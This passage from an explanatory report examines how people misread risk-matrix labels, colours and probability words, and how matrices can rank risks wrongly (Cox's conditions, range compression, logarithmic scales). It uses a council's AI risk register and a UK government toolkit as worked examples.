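The labels matter far more than anything else in the table. A paragraph of text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.91, well above any matrix with the old labels. Growing cells made little difference, and the gap between them and standard cells was not significant in either experiment. Moving the key had no overall effect, though it seemed to help matrix readers slightly and to hinder text readers, probably because the extra figures made the sentences long and dense.

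Even with the best design, people got about seven of 18 questions wrong. The new labels also made people very slightly worse at the basic questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar. More people preferred the old labels (42%) than the new ones (35%), though those who had worked with the new labels liked both equally.

According to *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet about this research, the British government adopted part of the design, the growing cells, in its 2020 National Risk Register. The evidence for this change was weaker than the evidence for the other one.

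An organisation should check its own scale before copying the labels. They would roughly suit the council's severity columns, where the limits on financial loss rise from £10,000 to £50,000, £200,000 and £1 million. But they would be wrong for its likelihood rows, because "likely" starts at 50%, so "almost certain" can't be five times as probable. The council would do better to print the percentages in those rows.

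Numbers can also look more precise than they are. A severity of 625 looks like a measurement, even if it came from five people's guesses in a workshop. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge this but think vague words do more harm.

### A slight preference for reducing severity

Participants in both experiments also judged whether a local government should spend its money on making a flood less likely or less damaging. The two options cost the same, and each lowered the risk by one level on its axis. Since each level on both axes was five times the one below, either option would cut the expected loss by about four-fifths.

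People leaned towards reducing severity rather than likelihood, choosing severity about 55% of the time in the first experiment. The average score was 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always choose likelihood) to 1 (always choose severity). Square cells did not change this preference, although the researchers had suspected that the long sides of rectangular cells might exaggerate differences along one axis.

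Preferring a smaller disaster to a rarer one with the same expected loss can be reasonable for someone who fears ruin more than a series of small losses. The council may find slightly more support for a safeguard that limits the damage from a leak than for an equally effective one that prevents leaks.

### Professionals misread scales too

A study of avalanche warnings gives reason to doubt that experts would do better than Sutherland's participants, most of whom were members of the public. European forecasters publish a colour-coded danger level from 1 (low) to 5 (very high), and the danger is supposed to rise exponentially from one level to the next.

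Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 320 people who use Scottish forecasts to estimate the chance that someone crossing a large, steep slope would trigger an avalanche at each danger level. They asked 19 of Scotland's 24 active professional forecasters the same question, but only as a number of slopes out of 100.

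| Danger level | Users' average | Forecasters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 3% |
| Moderate | 24% | 17% |
| Considerable | 46% | 42% |
| High | 66% | 64% |
| Very high | 84% | 82% |

Both groups treated the levels as roughly equal steps of about 20 points, so they underestimated how much worse each level is than the last, especially near the top. They also greatly overestimated the chance itself. An earlier risk analysis that Ebert and colleagues cite suggests that 1% is a reasonable upper limit at the "considerable" level.

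Part of the result comes from the method, because participants answered on a slider that took only whole numbers from 0 to 100, and five levels that each multiply the last by ten can't fit on it. The researchers also applied a looser test, which required only that each step be bigger than the one before. The slider can easily show that pattern, but only about one in ten users and one in five forecasters produced it. Also, the probability of triggering an avalanche is just one of three factors behind the danger level, so some people may have understood that the overall danger rises faster.

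Most of the forecasters still read these levels as evenly spaced, even though they assign them every winter. A company's risk managers could easily do the same with a five-by-five grid whose rows are all the same height.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Governments can attach different percentages to the same word, as London and Brisbane do with "possible" and "unlikely", and readers interpret these words in their own ways too. The table below gives average interpretations from studies of several groups. The last column shows the ranges that the council took from the UK toolkit.

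The figure for "rare" comes from a systematic review, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. The figure for "unlikely" combines earlier studies of human readers and comes from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares language models with people. The figure for "possible" comes from the Scottish avalanche users, and the one for "likely" comes from a survey by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*.

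| Word | Average interpretation | Range on the council's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | Under 5% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–20% |
| Possible | 35% | 20–50% |
| Likely | 75% | 50–80% |

The averages for "possible" and "likely" fall well inside the council's ranges, but those for "rare" and "unlikely" don't. A councillor who reads that a harm is "rare" may picture a 10% chance, which is at least twice what the team meant. The average for "unlikely" is at the top of its range, so many readers will think of a figure the council would call "possible".

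Averages also hide wide disagreement. Among the 19 avalanche forecasters, who use these words in their work, estimates for "likely" ranged from 8 in 100 to 64 in 100, and ten forecasters put it at 50 or lower. Ebert and colleagues suggest that when the outcome can be fatal, a forecaster may regard even a 10% chance as high. In a risk matrix, this would mean that severity affects how readers interpret likelihood. They might assign a lower probability to "likely" in the catastrophic column than in the negligible one, though both cells are in the same row.

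Official scales add to the confusion by defining the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, in which "likely" means 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and 60% to 90% for NATO. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

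*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret five phrases consistently enough to build a standard scale from them: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The council's grid uses the middle three but has "almost certain" and "rare" at the ends. The council could replace these with "very likely" and "very unlikely" without any drawback.

Professional experience may not change which words people find clear. Jensen and colleagues surveyed people with at least two years' experience related to workplace safety about row and column headings. The responses confirmed, with minor changes, the words for severity and likelihood recommended after an earlier survey of students. But people can agree that "remote" is a good heading for the bottom row and still have different numbers in mind.

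### Put the numbers beside the words

Wintle and colleagues tested the obvious remedy on 924 people, mostly from Australia. Participants read sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate, and gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the authors meant. The researchers then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range:

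overlap = width of the shared range ÷ width of the two ranges combined

If the official range is 5% to 20% and someone answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

| How readers got the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| Link to a table | 39% |
| Pop-up when the mouse moves over the word | 40% |
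| In brackets after the word | 66% |

The link and the pop-up had little effect because fewer than half the people who had them used them even once. Defining likelihood levels in an appendix is likely to have as little effect. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes from earlier research that giving people a conversion table only slightly improves their consistency. It also reports that people sometimes reverse the intended order of the likelihood words, which would put a risk in the wrong row.

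This can be reconciled with Sutherland's finding that the position of the key made no overall difference, because Sutherland's separate key was always visible next to the grid, whereas Wintle's table was behind a link. A key probably works anywhere on the page, as long as readers don't have to look for it.

Wintle and colleagues tested four phrases and found that people interpreted "unlikely" least consistently, followed by "very unlikely". The spread of their best estimates was more than 50% larger for "unlikely" than for "likely". In AI risk assessment, catastrophic risks are often in the low-likelihood rows, so the most serious risks are often described in the words that readers interpret least consistently.

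A councillor might also ask a language model to summarise the register. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research by Belem and colleagues, who found that models interpret probability words much as people do, but that a model's prior beliefs about a statement distort its interpretation. A model that had learned to treat data leaks as common might take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than intended. Printing percentages in the register would reduce this risk.

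### Paying for a change of colour

None of these studies tested whether colour affects decisions. Suppose two safeguards each cut the council's expected losses by £10,000 a year. One moves a risk from a yellow cell to a green cell, and the other moves a risk between two yellow cells. A councillor who cares only about expected losses should value them equally. If councillors reliably prefer the first, they show what researchers call the boundary-crossing effect.

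Members of the same research group looked for this effect in two randomised studies, using two colour schemes. They asked people to choose between mitigations and to say how much they would pay for them. The two measures complement each other. A forced choice reveals which mitigation people prefer but not how strongly. If people would pay £10,000 for one safeguard and £14,000 for an equally effective one that changes the colour, the extra £4,000 is the price they put on the colour. (These sums are invented.)

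Sutherland and Protopopescu report in their leaflet that people's decisions were biased towards moving risks from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias and, according to the leaflet, are also the most likely to use risk matrices.

People who are good with numbers are, oddly, more easily swayed by colour. The researchers based their prediction on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information both as exact details and as a rough gist, and often decide by the gist. For example, the exact detail might be that a score fell from 8 to 6, and the gist that the risk went from worrying to fine. Numerate people may grasp the grid quickly enough to rely on its gist.

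Alternatively, less numerate people may have found the task confusing and answered almost at random, which would make any effect of colour on them hard to detect. This is plausible because numeracy predicted how well people compared risks in Sutherland's first experiment. If the first explanation is right, training people to read the grid could make the bias worse, whereas if the second is right, training would only make an existing bias visible.

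The researchers call their evidence preliminary, which seems right. The effect may exist only in part of the population, and subgroup results are more likely to be flukes than results that hold for everybody. Other teams should try to reproduce the finding before anyone treats it as settled.

The preference can also be partly rational outside an experiment. The council lets green risks go ahead without further action, so a safeguard that turns a risk green saves staff time as well as reducing losses. A reader might reasonably assume that whoever drew the boundary had a reason for putting it there. Preferring the change of colour is a clear mistake only when the boundary is arbitrary and nothing depends on it. But many boundaries are close to arbitrary, as the hospitals' 28 colourings of one grid showed, and some large reductions in risk don't change the colour at all.

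### Other evidence on colour

Research on colour offers little support for general rules such as red making people more careful or green reassuring them, though designers often assume them. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 299 reports of experiments that varied colour in tasks involving attention, self-control or emotional information. It grouped these into 294 sets of related studies, 71% of which contained both detected effects and null results. The studies differed too much to combine into an average effect, and the review establishes no general benefit or harm from any particular colour.

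Colour seems to help people find things, but it is less clear that it changes what they think. In one experiment in the review, people found a red link on a small screen faster than a black one. In another, full-colour warning labels held people's gaze longer than black-and-white ones but did not change their beliefs or intentions. A red cell may therefore draw a councillor's eye first but have little influence on the vote.

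Tang and colleagues point out that colours often differ in lightness as well as hue, which makes it hard to tell which caused an effect. This matters for risk displays because people may take darker areas to be riskier. Matzen (2025) found evidence of this "dark-is-more" bias in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, which followed up an earlier experiment in which people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a map used transparency to show levels of risk.

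The usual traffic-light colours don't get steadily darker, because yellow is normally lighter than green. If the bias towards reading darker colours as "more" carries over to matrices, which nobody seems to have tested, medium risks could look milder than low ones at a glance. A single colour that runs from pale to dark would avoid this problem. There would still be boundaries between the shades, though, so people might still overvalue safeguards that move a risk across one.

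### Readers who can't tell red from green

About one in twelve men of European descent has some form of colour blindness, as does a much smaller share of women. The most common forms make red and green hard to distinguish. On a before-and-after display, a risk that went from red to green may appear to these readers as two similar brownish cells, while a smaller improvement from red to yellow is obvious.

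The international standard for colour-coded emergency alerts recommends never relying on colour alone. It advises designers to add text, numbers, shapes or symbols, and to keep the colours in a fixed order so that their position also conveys the meaning. It also recommends white text on red and green, black text on yellow, as few levels as possible, and no more than seven colours.

The worst corner of a matrix stays in one place, so readers can judge a risk by its position as well as its colour. Any row of the council's register can be any colour, so every coloured cell should also contain the word "red", "yellow" or "green", or the score. Printing the page in black and white is a quick way to check that the ratings are still clear without colour.

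### Would AI risks give the same results?

No published experiment appears to have tested how people read a matrix of AI risks, with or without colour. The comprehension studies used imaginary floods, avalanches and intelligence reports, and most of their participants were not professional risk assessors.

The closest work with AI experts is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Its participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance. But nobody checked whether other people could read those experts' ratings correctly, or whether a coloured grid would have changed their choices.

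There is little reason to expect labels of 1 to 5 to work better for AI than for other risks, because the arithmetic of a fivefold scale is the same for a flood and a data leak. Findings about probability words are less certain to carry over. Wintle and colleagues note that in earlier research on the IPCC's reports, people's beliefs about climate change were related to how they interpreted the words. Their study of intelligence reports, however, found no link between people's political views and their best estimates. People hold strong and opposing views on AI, so a sceptic and a pessimist could easily read "unlikely" differently when it describes an AI catastrophe.

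The boundary-crossing effect could be stronger for AI, because estimates of AI risks are often very uncertain and people might rely on colour when they have little other information. It could also be weaker, because a developer's safety team may know its risks so well that it ignores the colours. An experiment could test this by giving AI professionals pairs of equally effective safeguards, shown on a coloured grid to half of them and an uncoloured grid to the rest.

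### When colour is worth using

Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend avoiding colour when the aim is "to inform, rather than to persuade". The distinction is useful because some displays are meant to prompt action. On the standard scale for emergency alerts, green means no action is needed, yellow means prepare, and red means act at once. People facing a flood need to know whether to leave, not how much the probability of the water reaching them has changed in the past hour.

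Colour suits the council for the same reason when each colour corresponds to an action staff must take. If a red risk stops the launch and a yellow one needs further work, a director with 40 rows to check should be able to spot the red ones quickly. Crossing a colour boundary then changes what staff must do, so it makes sense for readers to pay attention to it.

Choosing between safeguards is a different task, because councillors need to know how much risk each one removes for its price. The council could leave the grid uncoloured at this stage and print the estimated risk with and without each safeguard. It could add colour to the final register once it has decided which safeguards to buy and the only remaining question is who has to act.

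## When does a matrix rank risks wrongly?

A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order, so even a reader who understands it perfectly can reach the wrong conclusion. Cox (2008) made the best-known mathematical case against matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk the higher rating, and that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. How much this matters depends on how people build the matrix and what they use it for.

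### A reversal on the UK scale

Suppose the council adds two risks to its register, a 4% chance of losing £10 million and a 60% chance of losing £40,000. Appendix 3 of the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* puts losses over £1 million at level 5 and losses of £10,000 to £50,000 at level 2, which gives these scores.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | 4% (level 1) | £10 million (level 5) | 5 | £400,000 |
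| Small loss | 60% (level 4) | £40,000 (level 2) | 8 | £24,000 |

The small loss gets the higher score, although the expected loss from the large one is almost 17 times as big (£400,000 against £24,000). With the council's colours, the small loss is yellow and the large one is green, so the council would work on the small loss and accept the large one.

The levels shrink differences in severity much more than differences in likelihood. The small loss is 15 times as likely as the large one, and its likelihood level is four times as high. The large loss is 250 times as severe, but its severity level is only two and a half times as high.

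This bias affects most of the scale. The lower limit for financial losses rises four- or fivefold at each step. The lower limit for likelihood rises fourfold at the first step, but only 2.5-fold and 1.6-fold at the next two. Multiplying the levels ignores this difference, so it tends to rank frequent harms too high relative to severe ones.

### Changing the numbers changes the order

The levels are ordinal, so the numbers on them are only labels. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply two ratings written as words, but multiplying them seems reasonable once the words have numbers. Krisper lists several numbering schemes that put the levels in the same order. The table below applies some of them to the council's two risks.

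| Numbers for the five levels | Rule | Large loss | Small loss | Top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Multiply | 5 | 8 | Small loss |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Multiply | 0 | 3 | Small loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Add | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Multiply | 16 | 16 | Tie |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (lowest score is worst) | Multiply | 5 | 8 | Large loss |

The first and last rows have the same scores, 5 and 8, but opposite priorities. Some organisations do number their levels downwards. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers that recommend matrices for the oil and gas industry, and five of those papers did this, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of their work in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT.

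The three researchers also moved the boundaries between levels, and this changed the ranking except where severity was numbered upwards. The UK scale numbers severity upwards, but its ranking can still change. If its lowest likelihood boundary were 3% instead of 5%, the large loss would move to level 2, score 10 and rank above the small loss.

Their third complaint is about the "lie factor", a measure of how far a graphic exaggerates or shrinks the differences in its data. A matrix distorts these differences by different amounts in different places, so a reader can't correct for the distortion by learning one rule. A logarithmic chart also shrinks large differences, but it applies the same rule to all the data.

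A lookup grid avoids the arithmetic but can still rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses the grid in *MIL-STD-882C*, the US military standard of 1993. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The first gets a medium rating because each spill is negligible, and the second gets a high rating. But the first spills 52.5 pounds over a week. If a pound of fuel does the same harm however it is spilled, the ratings are reversed.

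Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 6 and the plane 4, even though the plane leaks nearly eight times as much oil a year (200 litres against 26). Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, which is a miscalculation that makes the plane's leak look only twice as large. This wrong ranking depends on rounding "every six months" to "yearly". Rounding it to "monthly" would give the plane 8.

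Both examples illustrate what Krisper calls risk inversion, one of 24 faults in a catalogue that covers every stage from choosing the factors to making the decision. The total makes matrices seem worse than they are, because many faults overlap and some also affect other methods. Krisper acknowledges, for example, that a team that forgets an important factor will get a poor answer with any method.

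### Range compression and rare catastrophes

Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving identical ratings to very different risks. The UK toolkit's "under 5%" row covers both a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, which differ by a factor of 40,000. Severity scales have the same problem at the top. JPT gives the example of an oil company whose highest severity level starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss would get the same rating as a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

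A guest article for Wolters Kluwer criticises an example severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization because the table has no level for one or a few deaths. An assessor would have to put those deaths in the same category as mass casualties.

A risk matrix compresses rare AI catastrophes on both axes, because the lowest likelihood level has no lower limit and the highest severity level has no upper limit. For example, an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people means 40,000 expected deaths if its probability is 4% and one if its probability is one in a million, but both risks score 5 (likelihood 1 × severity 5).

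A harm with a likelihood under 5% can score at most 5, the same as an almost certain loss of £5,000. A developer that ranked its risks on this scale would therefore put every catastrophe it considered less than 5% likely below a 60% chance of losing £40,000. The UK government did not write the toolkit for such risks. The weighting the toolkit allows would move all these catastrophes up the list, but would still give a 4% risk of catastrophe the same score as a one-in-a-million risk.

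Compression can also hide disagreements. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4% and another at one in 100,000, both write "1" on their rating sheets. A workshop facilitator would see perfect agreement and move on.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox also set three conditions that a matrix must meet to rank risks sensibly. He defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, with both measured from 0 to 1. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the conditions and sketches the proofs.

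Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell. This is a modest requirement because it doesn't restrict how yellow risks compare with red or green ones. But the retailer's three-by-three grid, the first example above, doesn't meet it. On that grid, a 60% chance of losing £12,000 (an expected loss of £7,200) is red, while a 4% chance of losing £900,000 (an expected loss of £36,000) is green.

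Weak consistency rules out a red cell that shares an edge with a green one. A curve through all the combinations of likelihood and severity that give the same risk slopes downwards, because a more likely harm must be less severe for the product to stay the same. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve that meets the shared edge cuts across it. Part of the green cell then lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it, so some green risks are higher than some red ones.

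For example, suppose two neighbouring cells both cover likelihoods from 0.5 to 0.75. The green one covers severities from 0.25 to 0.5, and the red one from 0.5 to 0.75. A risk of 0.74 × 0.49 = 0.36 would then be green, while a smaller risk of 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26 would be red.

The bottom row and the left column can't contain a red cell either. The bottom row includes likelihoods close to zero, so each of its cells contains risks close to zero, which are smaller than some of the risks in the green corner. The same applies to the left column, which includes severities close to zero. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

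The second condition, betweenness, is that a small rise in both likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red. The retailer's grid also fails this condition. A 4.9% chance of losing £990,000 is green and a 5.1% chance of losing £1.01 million is red, though the expected losses are £48,510 and £51,510.

The third condition, consistent colouring, requires equal risks to have the same colour. No grid can fully meet this condition, because the curves of equal risk run through several cells and never follow their edges. Cox therefore applies it only to red and green. A cell should be red if it contains risks as great as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. The rule for green is the reverse, and cells that contain both kinds of risk can be yellow.

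Cox proved that a matrix that meets all three conditions has an entirely green bottom row and left column. The second row from the bottom and the second column from the left contain no red, since a red cell there would share an edge with a green one. With three colours, this leaves only one possible design for a three-by-three matrix.

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
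|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

There is also only one design for a four-by-four matrix, and Krisper reports that Cox found two for a five-by-five.

Copying this design for catastrophic AI risks would be a mistake, because every harm in the bottom row is green, however severe. That is reasonable on Cox's scale, where the high-severity column runs from 0.67 to 1 and the worst harm in it is only one and a half times as bad as the mildest, but not when the same column contains both a single death and a pandemic. A matrix can meet all of Cox's conditions on paper and still show the largest risk as green if its severity scale covers a much wider range than he assumed.

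### Testing the Australian grid

The grid in the Australian Government's 2024 pilot, since replaced, does better than the retailer's. None of its high cells shares an edge with a low cell or lies in the bottom row or left column. It also meets the betweenness condition, because every upward path from a low cell to a high cell passes through a medium cell. These checks depend only on the layout of the ratings.

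However, this matrix can't meet all three conditions under Cox's assumptions. The bottom row and left column should be entirely low, but they contain four medium cells: rare harms that are major or severe, and insignificant harms that are likely or almost certain. The second row from the bottom also contains a high cell, for unlikely but severe harms.

A tester has to decide what the axes measure to find out which condition fails. If both axes run from 0 to 1 in five equal steps, the smallest high risk is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, at the bottom corner of the "unlikely, severe" cell. The largest low risk is 0.4 × 0.4, also 0.16, at the top corner of the "unlikely, minor" cell. Weak consistency therefore holds, apart from a tie at the boundary. Consistent colouring fails because "possible, moderate" is medium and covers risks from 0.16 to 0.36, while "unlikely, severe" is high and covers almost the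 same range, from 0.16 to 0.40.

But the likelihood steps are unequal. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* puts the boundaries at about 5%, 30%, 60% and 90%. If the severity steps stay equal, a 6% chance of a harm of 0.82 is rated high and a 29% chance of a harm of 0.39 is rated low. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.05 for the first and 0.11 for the second, so the larger risk has the lower rating and the grid no longer meets even weak consistency.

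It passes again if severity rises steeply. Suppose the boundaries between the severity levels are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of harm. The smallest high risk is then 9 (a 90% chance of 10 units), and the largest low risk is 5 (a 5% chance of 100 units). The matrix would also pass if each boundary were some other fixed multiple of the one before it, between about 2.5 and 18.

The agency describes severity only in words, so its advice doesn't establish whether the steps between levels are equal or tenfold. Its privacy scale goes from a small group of people to "a vast number of individuals", which fits tenfold steps better than equal ones. If the steps are tenfold, officials can trust the difference between a high and a low rating, but not between a medium rating and either of those.

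### When severe harms are rare

A matrix does worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be less likely. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in this case because tossing a coin can give a better ranking.

His example is a two-by-two matrix for risks whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so likelihood falls as severity rises. The boundary between low and high is 0.5 on both axes. A risk is medium if one of its ratings is high, and low if neither is.

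| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The risk rated low is more than twice as large as either risk rated medium. Every risk on this line that is rated low has a product above 0.125, and every one rated medium has a product below it, so whenever the matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it ranks them wrongly.

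If the risks are spread evenly along the line, two chosen at random have different ratings 44% of the time, and the matrix ranks those pairs wrongly. In the other 56% of cases the ratings match, and someone who tosses a coin to choose between them will be right half the time. Using the matrix and tossing a coin for ties therefore gives the right ranking in about 28% of cases, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

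Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern in many or most of the situations where people use matrices, because organisations have already worked to make their most serious hazards rare. AI systems seem likely to follow it too, because a chatbot makes small mistakes every day, while the disasters people worry about most are much less likely. But Cox's example is extreme, since it has only four cells and every risk lies exactly on the line.

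### A test on blood infections

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. They took most of the frequencies from records of blood donors between 1987 and 1996, and rated severity by judgement on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation.

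The matrix worked well for the real infections, and the researchers found no reversals between colours. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, was rated medium and had a calculated risk of 90, while no infection rated low had a risk above 3. But range compression was obvious, since the risks rated low ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. The researchers noted that the data contained no high risks, probably because blood services had already dealt with them.

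To find a reversal, they had to generate four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5. TT virus, a real infection, was rated low, although its risk was 10 according to the same curve and 3 according to the original data.

The choice of colours seems to have caused this reversal. With the study's severity values, the cell for TT virus covers risks of 1 and above, while the cells for the two hypothetical hazards cover risks from about 0.1 to 1. If the researchers had coloured the cells by the product, TT virus would have been rated higher. The study therefore confirms that a negative correlation can lead a badly coloured grid to rank risks wrongly, but it doesn't show that such a correlation usually has this effect on a well-coloured one. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices,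 but only to inform decisions, not to drive them.

### One risk with three scores

Many risks have more than one possible severity, but Cox's argument so far assumes that each has only one. Cox also objects that nobody can categorise an uncertain severity objectively. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a leak. Nine leaks in ten would cost the council £20,000, but one in ten would expose everything and cost £5 million. The average cost of a leak is £518,000.

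| How the assessor describes the leak | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical leak | 9% (level 2) | £20,000 (level 2) | 4 |
| Average leak | 10% (level 2) | £518,000 (level 4) | 8 |
| Worst leak | 1% (level 1) | £5 million (level 5) | 5 |

All three descriptions are accurate, but the average leak is yellow and the other two are green. A team can prevent this inconsistency by deciding in advance which description to use. The average is the best choice for someone who cares about expected losses, although it describes a leak that will never happen.

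*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) offers a more complete solution for public warnings. It starts from a forecast that gives a probability for each level of severity, and includes a way to check the warnings afterwards. This approach suits weather forecasters, who make predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have no comparable record.

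### Decision-makers who don't go by expected loss

The council's ranking is wrong by almost anyone's standards, not only by expected loss. The large loss is one-fifteenth as likely as the small one, so it should come first for anyone who thinks losing £10 million is more than 15 times as bad as losing £40,000, as almost everyone would. People who fear ruin would give the large loss even more weight than its expected value implies, which makes the matrix's ranking look worse.

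The one realistic exception is a company with only £500,000, which can't lose £10 million of its own money. Its expected loss from the large risk is 4% of £500,000, or £20,000, which is less than the £24,000 from the small one. The matrix therefore ranks the two risks correctly for the shareholders but wrongly for whoever bears the other £9.5 million. The same is true of a small AI developer whose product could cause enormous damage, so its severity scale needs to count everyone's losses.

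Some features of the Australian grid are reasonable if the government especially wants to avoid severe harm. For example, the grid rates "unlikely, severe" above "possible, moderate" even where the expected harm is about the same. Testing such a grid fairly would mean replacing the amount of harm with a number for how bad the government thinks that harm is, then repeating the calculations.

Red and green cells still couldn't share an edge. The proof requires only that the curve slope downwards, which it does for anyone who would accept a slightly more likely harm if it were slightly less severe. The proof doesn't apply to a company with a fixed rule, such as never accepting more than a 1% chance of a death. That rule is a straight line across the grid, so a matrix can represent it exactly.

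### Repairs to the scales

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic axes, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one before. The Ministry of Defence gives an example of such levels: a likelihood between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year, and a severity between 1 and 10 deaths (with injuries counted as fractions of a death). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

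log(risk) = log(likelihood) + log(severity)

Curves of equal risk therefore become straight diagonal lines, and a designer can colour the cells along them. With tenfold steps, each cell covers a hundredfold range of risk. That range overlaps with those of cells on the next diagonal, so the matrix can still rank two risks wrongly when one is up to ten times the other. The ranges of cells two diagonals apart don't overlap, so a grid with at least one yellow diagonal between green and red is weakly consistent.

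This deals with the largest reversals and much of the range compression, but only for levels with limits at both ends. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers local emergencies such as terrorist attacks and contaminated food, has likelihood boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, which split the UK toolkit's "under 5%" row into three. If the council used these rows with its existing severity levels, the large loss would correctly rank above the small one, scoring 3 × 5 = 15 against 5 × 2 = 10.

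The drawback is that a 30% chance and a 90% chance now share the top row. The bottom row still has no lower limit, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe gets the same rating as a one-in-a-thousand one. A developer could add more rows, but they would help only if its experts could tell a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-100,000 chance, which they probably can't do for an unprecedented AI catastrophe.

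In 2015, Duijm also recommended logarithmic scales, and added that colours should never indicate lower risk as likelihood or severity increases. This colour rule catches only the worst mistakes. The retailer's grid satisfies it but fails all three of Cox's conditions.

His more radical suggestion was to replace the cells with a continuous diagram that plots each risk at its own likelihood and severity. The designer can then draw the colour boundaries along curves of equal risk. This removes the reversals caused by rectangular cells and stops two risks from tying just because they share a cell, but it can't correct a bad estimate.

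### Talbot's defence

Julian Talbot, a security risk consultant, defends matrices without denying the mathematics. In one article, he plots five hypothetical risks that have different expected losses but are all rated medium, and says that the matrix "hides an unpleasant truth". But Talbot (2018) also argues that a matrix helps to keep a workshop on track and promotes discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating.

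Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, which also advertises software for making them, replies to Cox point by point. His best reply is to the objection that colours are a bad guide to spending. Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, an organisation evaluates its risks after analysing them, so it shouldn't allocate money by colour. That is a good answer for organisations that follow the standard, but it doesn't help the council, whose rule is to accept anything green.

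On poor resolution, Talbot says that a register rarely needs more than about 30 risks, and treating the top ten well usually takes care of the next 20. Ties between risks then matter less. But this works only if the matrix ranks the right ten risks highest, and on the UK scale it might leave the £10 million loss out of the top ten.

He is less convincing on negative correlation, which he calls a challenge for every method of risk assessment. Anyone with the estimates in Cox's example could multiply them to rank the risks correctly, so the ranking errors come from the matrix. He is right, though, that rare disasters and frequent accidents need different management.

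Talbot also complains that critics choose badly designed matrices, including two-by-two grids that hardly anyone uses. This complaint is fair in the case of Cox's example of negative correlation. Talbot agrees with the critics that multiplying likelihood by severity sets a matrix up to fail, but he thinks this is easy to fix. The UK government nevertheless published a toolkit in September 2026 that multiplies the two.

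None of these objections defeats Talbot's argument for using a matrix to prompt discussion, and Cox's proofs don't address that use. In the council's workshop, the disagreement about the likelihood of a leak led the engineer to the old test account, and it would have done so whatever the matrix's colours.

Screening is more demanding because nobody may look again at a large risk that the matrix rates green, whereas putting two risks in the wrong order doesn't matter if staff will examine both more closely. An organisation can guard against missing a large risk by sending every harm in the top severity column for a closer look, however unlikely it seems. The Australian pilot did this by rating rare but severe harms as medium, which triggered a full assessment. Cox's theorem would have made that cell green, which would have been less safe for screening.

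## Can a matrix show that overall risk is acceptable?

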